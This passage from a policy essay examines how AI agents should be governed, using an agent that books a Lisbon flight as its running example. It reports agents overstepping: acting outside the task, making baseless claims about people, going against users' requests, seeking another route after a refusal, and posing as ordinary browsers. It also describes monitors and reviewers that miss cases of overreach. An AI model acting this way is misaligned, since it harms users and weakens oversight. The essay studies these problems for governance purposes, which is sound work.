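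Independence has limits too. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a company with a loyal product may later find it more profitable to put other interests ahead of its users', and that many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient. An independent agent also needs access to the websites where people shop, which some large platforms resist. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) argues for a legal right of access so that a loyal agent can, for example, compare flights across airlines. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

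### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a law that combines a right of access with a duty of loyalty. Warner's office (2026) published a discussion draft for comment on 29 June 2026, and he introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending there. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

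The details below come from the June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main parts in the bill Warner introduced.

The duty to admit outside agents applies to any online service with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the US in any month of the past year. Shops, social media, personal finance and AI services can all qualify. Amazon would be covered, but an airline that sells flights to Lisbon might well be too small.

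Each of these platforms would have to maintain an interface that lets a user's chosen agent shop, post or change settings "on the same terms as a user". A platform that connects its own agent to its service would have to offer rivals a functionally equivalent connection. It could set security standards and charge reasonable fees for heavy use. If the platform refused access on security grounds, the agent's provider could appeal to the FTC.

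A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agent used the interface. The FTC could let providers register by declaring their own compliance, and it or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC could later deregister a provider that broke its duties. Even a person who runs an AI agent at home only for themselves counts as a provider and would have to register, which seems excessive.

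An agent that controls the user's own browser and visits a platform as if it were the user might never have to register, because registration is a condition of using the special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address such agents. Goodman worries about the register because the FTC may be less independent than the bill assumes, now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies in Trump v. Slaughter (2026).

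In its one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office calls the draft bill's central obligation a "duty of loyalty". Under section 3(g), an agent may not benefit itself "to the detriment of the user", cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would. It may not sell the user's data or use it for advertising or profiling. No contract or consent can waive these duties.

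The wording has an odd gap because it prohibits benefits to the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software, and software gains nothing from a commission. A court would probably read the term to include the provider, but the wording doesn't mention a parent company or an advertiser.

The draft requires the agent to keep real-time records of what it does for the user and to provide them on request. The Lisbon user could find out which sites the agent had visited and what it had bought. The draft doesn't require a record of why the agent preferred one fare over another.

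**Limits on delegation.** An agent may not pass its authority to another company's AI system unless the user has specifically authorised this and the other system owes the user the same duties. For example, if the Lisbon agent handed the booking to a travel site's agent, the site's agent would also have to be loyal to the user. A travel site that relies on commissions might refuse to take part.

The FTC could recognise independent bodies that certify agents. A certified agent would be presumed to comply with its duties, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. A certifier would not be allowed to get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but it could get all of it from the industry as a whole.

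The FTC would enforce the law and count each affected user separately when setting a fine. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't determine who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, so the Lisbon user would still have to rely on contract and consumer law to recover the £410.

Providers could still make money. Senator Mark Warner's office suggests in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) that they could charge users, show adverts that don't rely on tracking, or perhaps use affiliate links, which pay a commission when someone buys. A provider could use such links only if it did not put its own interests above the user's. The table applies this to five things an agent might do.

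| What the AI agent does | Likely result under the June draft |
|---|---|
| Buys the £240 ticket for the commission when the £190 one is equally good | A breach, if a benefit to the provider counts as a benefit to the agent |
| Buys the £190 ticket, on which the provider earns a commission | Probably allowed |
| Shows an advert for Lisbon hotels because the user is searching for Lisbon flights | Probably allowed |
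| Uses the user's old emails to choose the advert | A breach |
| Buys the £410 ticket for the wrong week by mistake | A breach of the user's directions, but the provider answers to the FTC only if it lacked reasonable safeguards or such breaches form a pattern |

### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known criticism of information fiduciaries in a 2019 *Harvard Law Review* article. Directors of an American company already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that managers can't also put users first when the company earns its money by studying them and selling advertisers access to them. They also feared that the word "fiduciary" would make dominant companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as competition law. Khan later chaired the FTC, the agency that would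 enforce Warner's bill.

Balkin replied that directors must serve shareholders within the law. Companies may not break environmental law to raise their profits, and if Congress enacted a duty of loyalty, they could not break that either. Law firms and investment advisers also make profits for their owners while owing duties to their clients.

Balkin is right about the law, but Khan and Pozen's point about incentives still holds. A manager who is forbidden to favour the £240 fare still gains £12 by doing so, and a regulator has to detect it. Removing the incentive would be safer. The draft does this in part by banning the use of personal data for advertising. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to put pressure on businesses that depend on targeted adverts and to push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees.

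The draft is also stricter than much of fiduciary law. A client can often accept a lawyer's conflict of interest after a proper explanation, but the draft would not let a user knowingly accept slightly more expensive flights in exchange for an agent that is free to use. This protects the many people who would click "agree" without reading, but it may also take away a cheap product that some people would have knowingly chosen.

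Warner's bill answers part of Khan and Pozen's criticism, because it doesn't rely on loyalty alone. A user who distrusts Amazon's agent could use another one, and Amazon would have to give it access. But this competition helps only users who notice that their agent is disloyal, and the buyer of a £240 ticket may never see the £190 fare.

### A wrong guess or a hidden commission

Suppose the £190 flight leaves at six in the morning and the £240 flight leaves at ten. The provider earns £12 on the later flight, but says the agent chose it because the user has avoided early flights. This may well be true. Goodman points out that shoppers care about price, quality, status and ethics, often in conflicting ways, and that an agent may have to infer what they want. A plausible but mistaken inference may be hard to tell from self-dealing.

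An action log would not settle whether an agent was loyal, because it would record what the agent bought but not why. Goodman adds that reliable explanations of an AI agent's reasoning are not yet available. An instruction can also be too vague to test anyone's loyalty. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than they expected.

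A regulator would do better to look at many purchases than at one. It could give the agent the same requests twice and change only which airline pays a commission. If the agent picked the ten o'clock flight in 40% of tests when that flight's airline paid no commission and in 60% when it paid £12, the users' dislike of early mornings could not explain the difference. Honest mistakes probably couldn't either, since they should be about equally common in both sets of tests.

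Outsiders can't easily run this test, because they don't control the commissions. Stocker and Lehr argue that good governance will depend on measurements that can detect when an agent departs from its user's interests. The draft requires the FTC to assess compliance regularly but doesn't specify tests like this one.

Courts have long had another way to avoid arguments about motive. In FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners (2014), a consultant negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of investors and took a €10 million commission from the seller without properly disclosing it. The UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the investors. The rule applies whether or not the buyer paid too much.

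A similar rule for AI agents would require a provider to pass on to the user any commission it hadn't disclosed and the user hadn't accepted. The provider would then gain nothing by secretly tilting the ranking. Warner's office has chosen a looser rule that allows affiliate links if they don't subordinate the user's interests, so somebody will have to decide in each case whose interests came first.

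### When every user has a loyal agent

An agent can be perfectly loyal to its user and still harm other people. Senator Mark Warner's office gives the example of agents that check the price of a product thousands of times an hour. Each user might save a little, while the platform pays for the traffic. Stocker and Lehr add that people with more money may get better agents and so better deals. A duty of loyalty wouldn't fix this, because a cheap agent can be loyal and still negotiate a worse deal.

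Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when several people's agents have to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five AI models in each. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The table gives average results for two of Anthropic's models, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

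| Setting | What counted as success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
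| Friends or colleagues sharing an order or booking | One user's particular request honoured | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% |

The shared bookings are most like the Lisbon trip. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 users had to agree on a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. In some scenarios they booked lodgings together, and their payments had to add up to the price. One user in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more than an equal share so that others could pay less.

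The separate agents usually failed because they paid before receiving their messages. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in a purchase, the agent that paid had been sent the request, but the request had reached the text the model was working from in only 47% to 67% of those runs, depending on the model. In 65% to 77% of all runs, at least one agent also changed the order in a way that went against the request. In more than half of the runs with the Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that it had no basis for.

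These results are weaker evidence against loyalty than they appear. The experiment compared one agent with several, not loyal agents with disloyal ones. An agent that pays before it reads its messages is careless, and may be no use to its own user either. The coordinator also had no commission to earn and could see everyone's requests, advantages that a real one might lack. A company that could see everyone's requests would often be a platform, with the conflicts of interest that Kapoor and his co-authors want to escape.

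Some simple changes closed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its waiting messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns with this change and 46% without it. Sonnet 5 agents did so in 62% and 30%. In the clinic, better instructions raised the separate agents' success rates to 95% and 92%, well above the coordinator's. Written house rules for the group bookings helped less, because agents often broke them.

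The researchers designed the scenarios to make users' requests conflict, so the failure rates aren't estimates of how often real groups will have problems. The results do suggest putting a safeguard in the service that the agents share. The check on unread messages was part of the shared booking service, and no single user's provider could have imposed it on the other agents.

Kapoor and his co-authors accept that agent advocates would not solve problems between agents. Warner's draft does little about them, because the duties in section 3(g) protect only the user. The draft would set up a working group on harm that agents cause to businesses and the government through fraud, misuse or mistakes, but its task doesn't include harm to other individuals. Human lawyers must be loyal to their clients but may not lie to a court. The draft has no equivalent rule for AI agents. The Lisbon user's agent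 would not clearly breach any duty in section 3(g) if it falsely told the friend's agent that the cheapest flat cost £600 to get the friend to pay more of the rent.

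## The view that agents must be identifiable and controllable

Someone who overpays the rent because of another person's AI agent can't complain to anyone without knowing whose agent it was. Other rules are also hard to enforce without information about the agent. A court needs evidence of what the user permitted, and a regulator looking for hidden commissions needs records of many purchases. Some researchers therefore want to start with ways to find out which agent acted, for whom and with what permission, and to stop it.

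Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, add that someone should be able to check how long a permission lasts and to withdraw it. Kolt argues that without such tools, consumers are unlikely to trust AI agents with important tasks, and policymakers can't tell whether their rules work.

Not every other rule depends on agents being identifiable. In the Lisbon example, the user knows which product bought the ticket, and the airline has the user's name and card number. Identification would help outsiders more, because an email or phone call from an AI agent may not show who is behind it.

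### The early proposals

Researchers worked on these tools before AI agents could do much. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers that show when an agent is involved, monitoring that flags problems as they happen, and logs that investigators can read afterwards. It also noted that agents at the time sometimes struggled with simple tasks.

Several of the same researchers later proposed a broader set of tools outside the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to driving lessons, and these tools to traffic lights and speed cameras. Just as a traffic light works on good and bad drivers alike, a spending limit on a payment server works with any model.

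### The Lisbon flight with every tool in place

Suppose the user asks again for a return flight to Lisbon under £250, and all the proposed tools exist.

The agent has an identifier, a unique code for the copy of the software that serves this user. The code links to a record of who provides the agent, which tools it can use and how it did in safety tests. It also links to a person or company that can be held responsible for the agent. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues compare this link to a car's number plate, which strangers can read but only some authorities can trace to the owner. The airline and the friend who gets an email with the wrong dates would both see the provider's name and the code.

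The record is only as reliable as the checks on its contents. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without examining them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

A code is also easy to copy, so the agent signs its requests to the airline's website. The provider publishes a public key and holds the matching secret key, which software uses to add a digital signature to each request. The airline's server checks the signature against the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so a valid one proves which provider's agent sent the request, but not that the user wanted to fly that week.

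Permissions deal with part of that problem. A common standard called OAuth lets an app use someone's account without the password. The account holder approves certain powers, and the service issues a token, a digital pass that lists those powers and expires after a set time. The app presents the token with each request. For the Lisbon trip, the payment company might issue a token that allows one return flight, up to £250, until midnight on Friday. Its server would refuse anything beyond that.

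The server has to add up the agent's payments and compare the total with £250. If it checked each payment separately, the agent could still buy two single tickets at £205 each. Chan and colleagues point out that tokens work for only one service at a time, so the payment token can't show that the same agent also emailed the friend, or that it passed part of the job to a second agent.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond the task. Neither a token nor a spending limit would detect the wrong dates.

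The action log would help explain a mistake like that. It would record each search, email and payment, with the time and the permission the agent relied on. If it also recorded where information came from, it would show that the dates came from an old email. The provider has a reason to alter a log that might be used against it in court, so the log needs protection from later changes. In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested that the services an agent uses should keep logs too. An investigator could then compare the provider's log with the airline's.

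Before the agent pays, the user sees an approval screen with the dates, the price and a warning that the ticket is non-refundable. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends warnings like this, which tell users whether they can reverse an action. It also points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the user rejects the £410 ticket without giving a reason, the agent might offer the two singles instead.

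Finally, the user can stop the agent, but if it is partway through submitting a booking form, somebody has to decide whether it should finish the step or abandon it. Any other agents it has started may keep running. In 2024, Chan and colleagues warned that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another one.

Undoing a purchase is harder still because it needs the seller's help. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites could open a separate channel for AI agents, with its own rules on reversing unintended actions. An airline might, for example, hold an agent's booking for an hour before taking payment. The airline would have little reason to do this unless agents brought it more customers or a law required it.

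These tools also differ in how many companies have to adopt them. A provider can introduce approval steps, logs and a stop button on its own, but identifiers and signatures have no effect until airlines and other site operators check them.

### Standards work in 2026

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to look at identity and permissions for AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project in February, with comments due by 2 April. The project would cover how to tell agents from people, control what agents may access, link them to the people they act for, log their actions, and trace the data they rely on.

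NIST plans to adapt existing standards. Besides OAuth, the paper lists SPIFFE, which gives a running piece of software its own cryptographic identity, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools. MCP already uses OAuth for permissions.

The paper leaves many of the hard problems as questions. Security engineers usually give software only the access it needs, a principle they call "least privilege". Booth and colleagues ask how to do this when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. They also ask how to tie a logged action to a particular human approval in a way nobody can later deny.

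The project would produce a practical guide for organisations, not binding rules. It would start with agents that businesses run on their own systems, where they have more control. NIST has left "external agents from untrusted sources" for a possible later stage. To the airline, a stranger's personal AI agent is one of these, so the first guide would do little for the Lisbon purchase.

Komaitis and Chowdhury also describe Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, which is meant to let agents from different companies find one another and work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has received proposals for agent identity and verifiable delegation. Komaitis and Chowdhury fear that these efforts will produce compatible protocols without any shared model of accountability. A chain of permissions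 might pass through several companies so that "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice", meaning that even a perfect record of who did what wouldn't determine who pays when something goes wrong.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of current practice. It covers 30 widely used or commercially important AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Each agent has 45 entries, eight of which concern safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on those topics, or 56%.

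| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about tests by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| A documented way to pause or stop it | 20 |
| Published technical details that help websites to recognise it | 7 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just the model inside it | 4 |
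| Digitally signed requests to websites | 1 |

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six others deliberately imitated ordinary visitors by identifying themselves as something like the Chrome browser and connecting from home or local internet addresses. Site operators therefore can't rely on being able to tell when a visitor is an agent. Whether an agent must identify itself to a website is a separate legal question.

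Control over the agents also varied. Four agents could work autonomously, but the researchers found no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not individual ones. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, worked without asking for approval once a user had started it, and the researchers found no safety evaluation of it.

The researchers relied on public information and didn't test the agents' behaviour, so they may have missed safeguards that the companies hadn't published. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments. The survey also predates Muse. Even so, a customer or regulator could not have compared these products on safety from what the companies published. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to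 set requirements.

Disclosure varied widely between companies. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer tasks, was the only one of the 30 agents with information in all eight safety entries. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one. Almost all of the 30 agents used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so evaluators could cover much of the market by testing a few models, provided they also tested the tools around them.

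### Six features that a regulator could require

A regulator could also set requirements for an agent's user interface. Several countries already do this for email by requiring marketing messages to include an easy way to unsubscribe. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 systems and identified six features that regulators could require. The examples in the middle column apply these features to the Lisbon trip.

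| Feature | How it could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | The user sees that the dates came from an old email | The displayed reasoning may not match how the model really reached its decision |
| Ways to interrupt and take over | The user stops the agent and finishes the booking by hand | Some actions may already be under way |
| Watch mode, which requires the user's supervision on sensitive pages | The user has to be present while the agent pays | People may be present without paying attention |
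| Rules that the user can set | The agent must ask before any non-refundable purchase | Rules may be vague or switch off safeguards |
| Memory that the user can read and edit | The user corrects the old dates before the search | Companies may bury the controls in a menu |
| A sandbox, or walled-off workspace, with a display of its condition | The user checks that the agent can't reach other files | It is unclear which measurements would reveal a leak |

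Companies already have commercial reasons to offer some of these features. Visible plans make an agent easier to use, for example, and many developers show them voluntarily. Feng and colleagues therefore want regulators to begin with features that companies have little reason to add, such as information about the condition of the sandbox. They also recommend tests on real users, because a required screen can backfire, as cookie banners did.

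One advantage of this approach is that an inspector can check much of it by using the product, for example by pressing the stop button and seeing whether the agent stops. Checking whether the displayed reasoning is accurate is much harder, and a misleading explanation might reassure the Lisbon user more than no explanation would.

### Whether people notice what they approve

Approval steps are the control that ordinary users meet most often. They work only if people read them.

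Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This may be because most requests should be approved, but Anthropic, like Meta's executives, warns that people start to approve by reflex, which it calls approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish, so a provider shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants fewer questions.

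Accident reports suggest the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, including a few of the same cases, the approval request was uninformative, for instance because it showed a technical command without its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only accidents, they can't show how often a user's review prevented one.

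Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the habits of a much larger group. New users of Claude Code let it work with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users.

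Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not as a loss of interest. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users watch and step in. The company therefore argues against laws requiring a person to approve every action. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

The interpretation is plausible for programming, which accounts for most use of Claude Code. A programmer can usually run the code, see that it fails and restore the old version. The interpretation is less convincing for shopping, because interrupting an agent after it has paid is too late. Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits from light rules, acknowledges that its findings may not apply to other fields. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but nearly half of the sample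 was software engineering. For an agent that books travel and sends emails, the share of irreversible actions would probably be higher.

A controlled experiment gives a better idea of what ordinary users catch. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

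One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model filters first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
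| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Questions to the user | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, mostly because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

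The results for the AI filter are at least as worrying. It sent all seven unrequested actions to the user every time, but people approved 142 of the 308 requests (46%). Better detection can't help much if users approve the actions it flags.

Yan's results may exaggerate the problem a little. An action counted as unrequested if the task didn't call for it, even if a user might have welcomed it. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which seems harmless. The group approved 32% of the other actions. Participants also weren't spending their own money. On the other hand, the session took about 11 minutes, so the experiment couldn't measure the fatigue that builds up over months. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, and the difference between that group and the filtered group was not statistically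 reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Software can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic built an automatic reviewer for Claude Code that checks each risky action against what the user asked for. In tests it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user had allowed. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic recommends it where there would otherwise be no review, but not as a replacement for careful human review of important systems.

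*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that employers could also plant known errors in an agent's work to check whether reviewers catch them, move people between tasks, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving. Most of this is impractical for a consumer. The Lisbon user can't hand over to a colleague after an hour, and wants the holiday booked. A provider could still plant the occasional error, such as an absurd fare it would never actually buy, and bring back more detailed warnings for users who approve it.

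### Two hundred actions a day

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the burden of approval grows. Suppose an AI agent takes 200 actions a day and makes one error in every 200. Its user reviews every action for ten seconds and misses three in ten errors.

time = 200 × 10 seconds = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes a day

missed errors = 200 × 1/200 × 0.3 = 0.3 a day, or about 110 a year

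The user would spend about 200 hours a year on reviews and still let through an error roughly every three days. These assumptions are not especially harsh, since people in the first group of Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per action and approved a larger share of the unrequested actions than assumed here.

Suppose only ten of the 200 daily actions are hard to reverse, and the agent asks only about those. If errors are spread evenly, about 18 a year fall among these ten, and the user misses five or six. The reviews take less than two minutes a day. If the user spent a full minute on each, they would take ten minutes, and the user would probably miss fewer errors.

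The other 190 actions would go ahead unreviewed, with almost one error a day among them. This is acceptable only if someone notices the errors and can undo them, which is why logs and spending limits matter even when approval steps work well. The sorting also has to be right, and the software may classify an email with the wrong dates as trivial.

### Whether to forbid full autonomy

Some researchers think better controls on very autonomous agents are not enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build such agents. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes a similar position.

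Mitchell and colleagues, of the AI company Hugging Face, rank systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths a programmer wrote, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to finish. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", and they fear it could override human control.

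They reviewed research and product marketing to see how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that more autonomy could bring benefits, such as greater efficiency, but also increased several risks. Mistakes can build on one another, and an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. To show what people contribute, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared different warning systems and realised there was no attack.

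The paper also presents the case for full autonomy. Some researchers think fully autonomous systems could help us understand human intelligence or make up for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) to be fully autonomous, and hope it will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should remain under some human control, and they see no clear benefit in giving up control completely.

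That reply is reasonable, since a system could presumably help with hunger without the power to override people. The definition of "fully autonomous" is a bigger problem. Coding agents write and run new code every day, often inside a sandbox. If that alone makes an agent fully autonomous, the proposal would ban ordinary products. If the agent must also escape the limits people set, the ban would cover few products that anyone intends to sell, and developers would still need a way to show that their limits hold.

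The ban wouldn't save the Lisbon user's £410 under either reading, because an agent that searches, fills in a form and pays with ready-made tools is one level below the top. The people in the missile alarm case could check one warning system against another, whereas a user at an approval step often sees only what the agent displays. So showing the user a second source, such as the calendar entry next to the proposed dates, might help more than adding another approval button.

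### What identifiers and logs reveal

A full record of what a personal AI agent does reveals much of its user's life. A log kept to explain the Lisbon ticket may also contain a medical appointment, a job application and an argument with a landlord. In 2024, Chan and colleagues warned that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance. Agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of their activity passes through one company.

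Identifiers have their own risks. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues notes that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Criminals could use a leaked list of identifiers to find valuable targets, learn which websites their agents visit and plant harmful instructions there. A permanent identifier could also let unrelated shops recognise the same customer.

How much privacy people lose when their agents are identifiable depends on what the agents are doing. An airline needs the passenger's name anyway, so an identifier on a ticket purchase reveals little new. A person whose agent reads about an illness loses much more privacy if the website can trace the visit to them. It would make sense to require a link to a responsible person for payments, contracts and messages to strangers, but not for ordinary reading.

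Technical choices can further reduce the loss of privacy. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only for a good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Booth and colleagues ask whether some of an agent's identity information should last only for a single task, which would make tracking harder. Monitoring doesn't always require storing data. Software can block a suspicious payment as it happens without keeping a copy of everything else.

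Chan and colleagues recommended giving each investigator only as much of the stored logs as the job requires. A regulator studying overspending may need only totals, while a court hearing one user's claim needs the entries for the disputed purchase. They also saw a tradeoff in how long to keep logs. Some harms, such as bias in hiring, become visible only after years, but longer storage gives people more time to steal or misuse the data.

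Identifiers also work least well against the people who most want to avoid them, because a criminal can download a model, run it on private hardware and leave out the identifier. Chan and colleagues considered asking cloud companies to watch for very large groups of agents, but a small fraud wouldn't need that much computing power. Most of the privacy loss would then fall on honest users, while identifiers would mainly help them with mistakes and disputes.

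A log that only the user could decrypt would suit a case like the Lisbon ticket, because the user could show a court the entries from that afternoon and keep the rest private. But a regulator looking for the same mistake across a million purchases would have to persuade thousands of people to share their logs.

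## Whether acting differs from influencing

A regulator who checks a million purchases by AI agents for the same mistake is treating the agents much like a social media feed, as a source of small harms spread over many people. But the main argument for giving agents separate rules is that they act, while recommender systems only influence what people do.

That argument has some force. The Lisbon purchase happened on one afternoon, with one airline, and cost £410, so a court can ask what the user had permitted and who should bear the loss. A feed that makes a million people slightly angrier about politics leaves no comparable record, and most of those people would deny that it had affected them.

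But an AI agent also chooses between options before it pays, and its choices may be biased the same way every time. If the bias is large, rules that cover only the purchase will miss much of the harm.

### What experiments on feeds can detect

Some of the largest experiments on feeds took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied people who left the platforms before the vote. Leaving had little or no effect on their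 political views.

A study can find no detectable effect without ruling out one large enough to matter. A Cato Institute brief on a study of political adverts in the same election reports that $1,000 of extra spending on Facebook and Instagram yielded no more than 30 net votes. Earlier research estimated about 6 per $1,000 for television adverts. The true figure for the online adverts may be close to zero, but a campaign would gladly pay $1,000 for far fewer than 30 votes.

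A newer experiment suggests why the 2020 studies found so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

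The likely explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they stopped using it. If so, a right to turn off personalised ranking may come too late for people who have used it for years. The evidence is not conclusive, because the effect appeared in a group of only about 1,200 people, who had chosen the chronological feed themselves and may differ from other users.

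*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feeds designed to be better for users. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some people got more news from reliable outlets, for example, and others got fewer insults and more posts that showed compassion or reasoning. On average, the feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. A 2025 experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a reduction of 2.1 points after ten days.

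Effects this small are expensive to find. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a simple two-group experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.12 requires about 1,100 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.027 requires about 22,000. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they compared each person's answers before and after the change, but they received only 3,739 responses to their last survey. They also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so the effect might be larger if the platforms made the change themselves.

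Even a perfect experiment would give only an average effect. A regulator could use it to establish that a feed had shifted opinion in a country, but a court couldn't use it to determine whether the feed had changed a particular claimant's mind. The Lisbon user doesn't face this difficulty in proving an effect on one person.

### What shopping agents choose

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked AI models to choose one of eight products on a page. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types, including toothpaste and washing machines. They shuffled the products and randomly changed prices, ratings and labels in each version to separate the effect of a label from the quality of the product.

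The table shows how three changes affect a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
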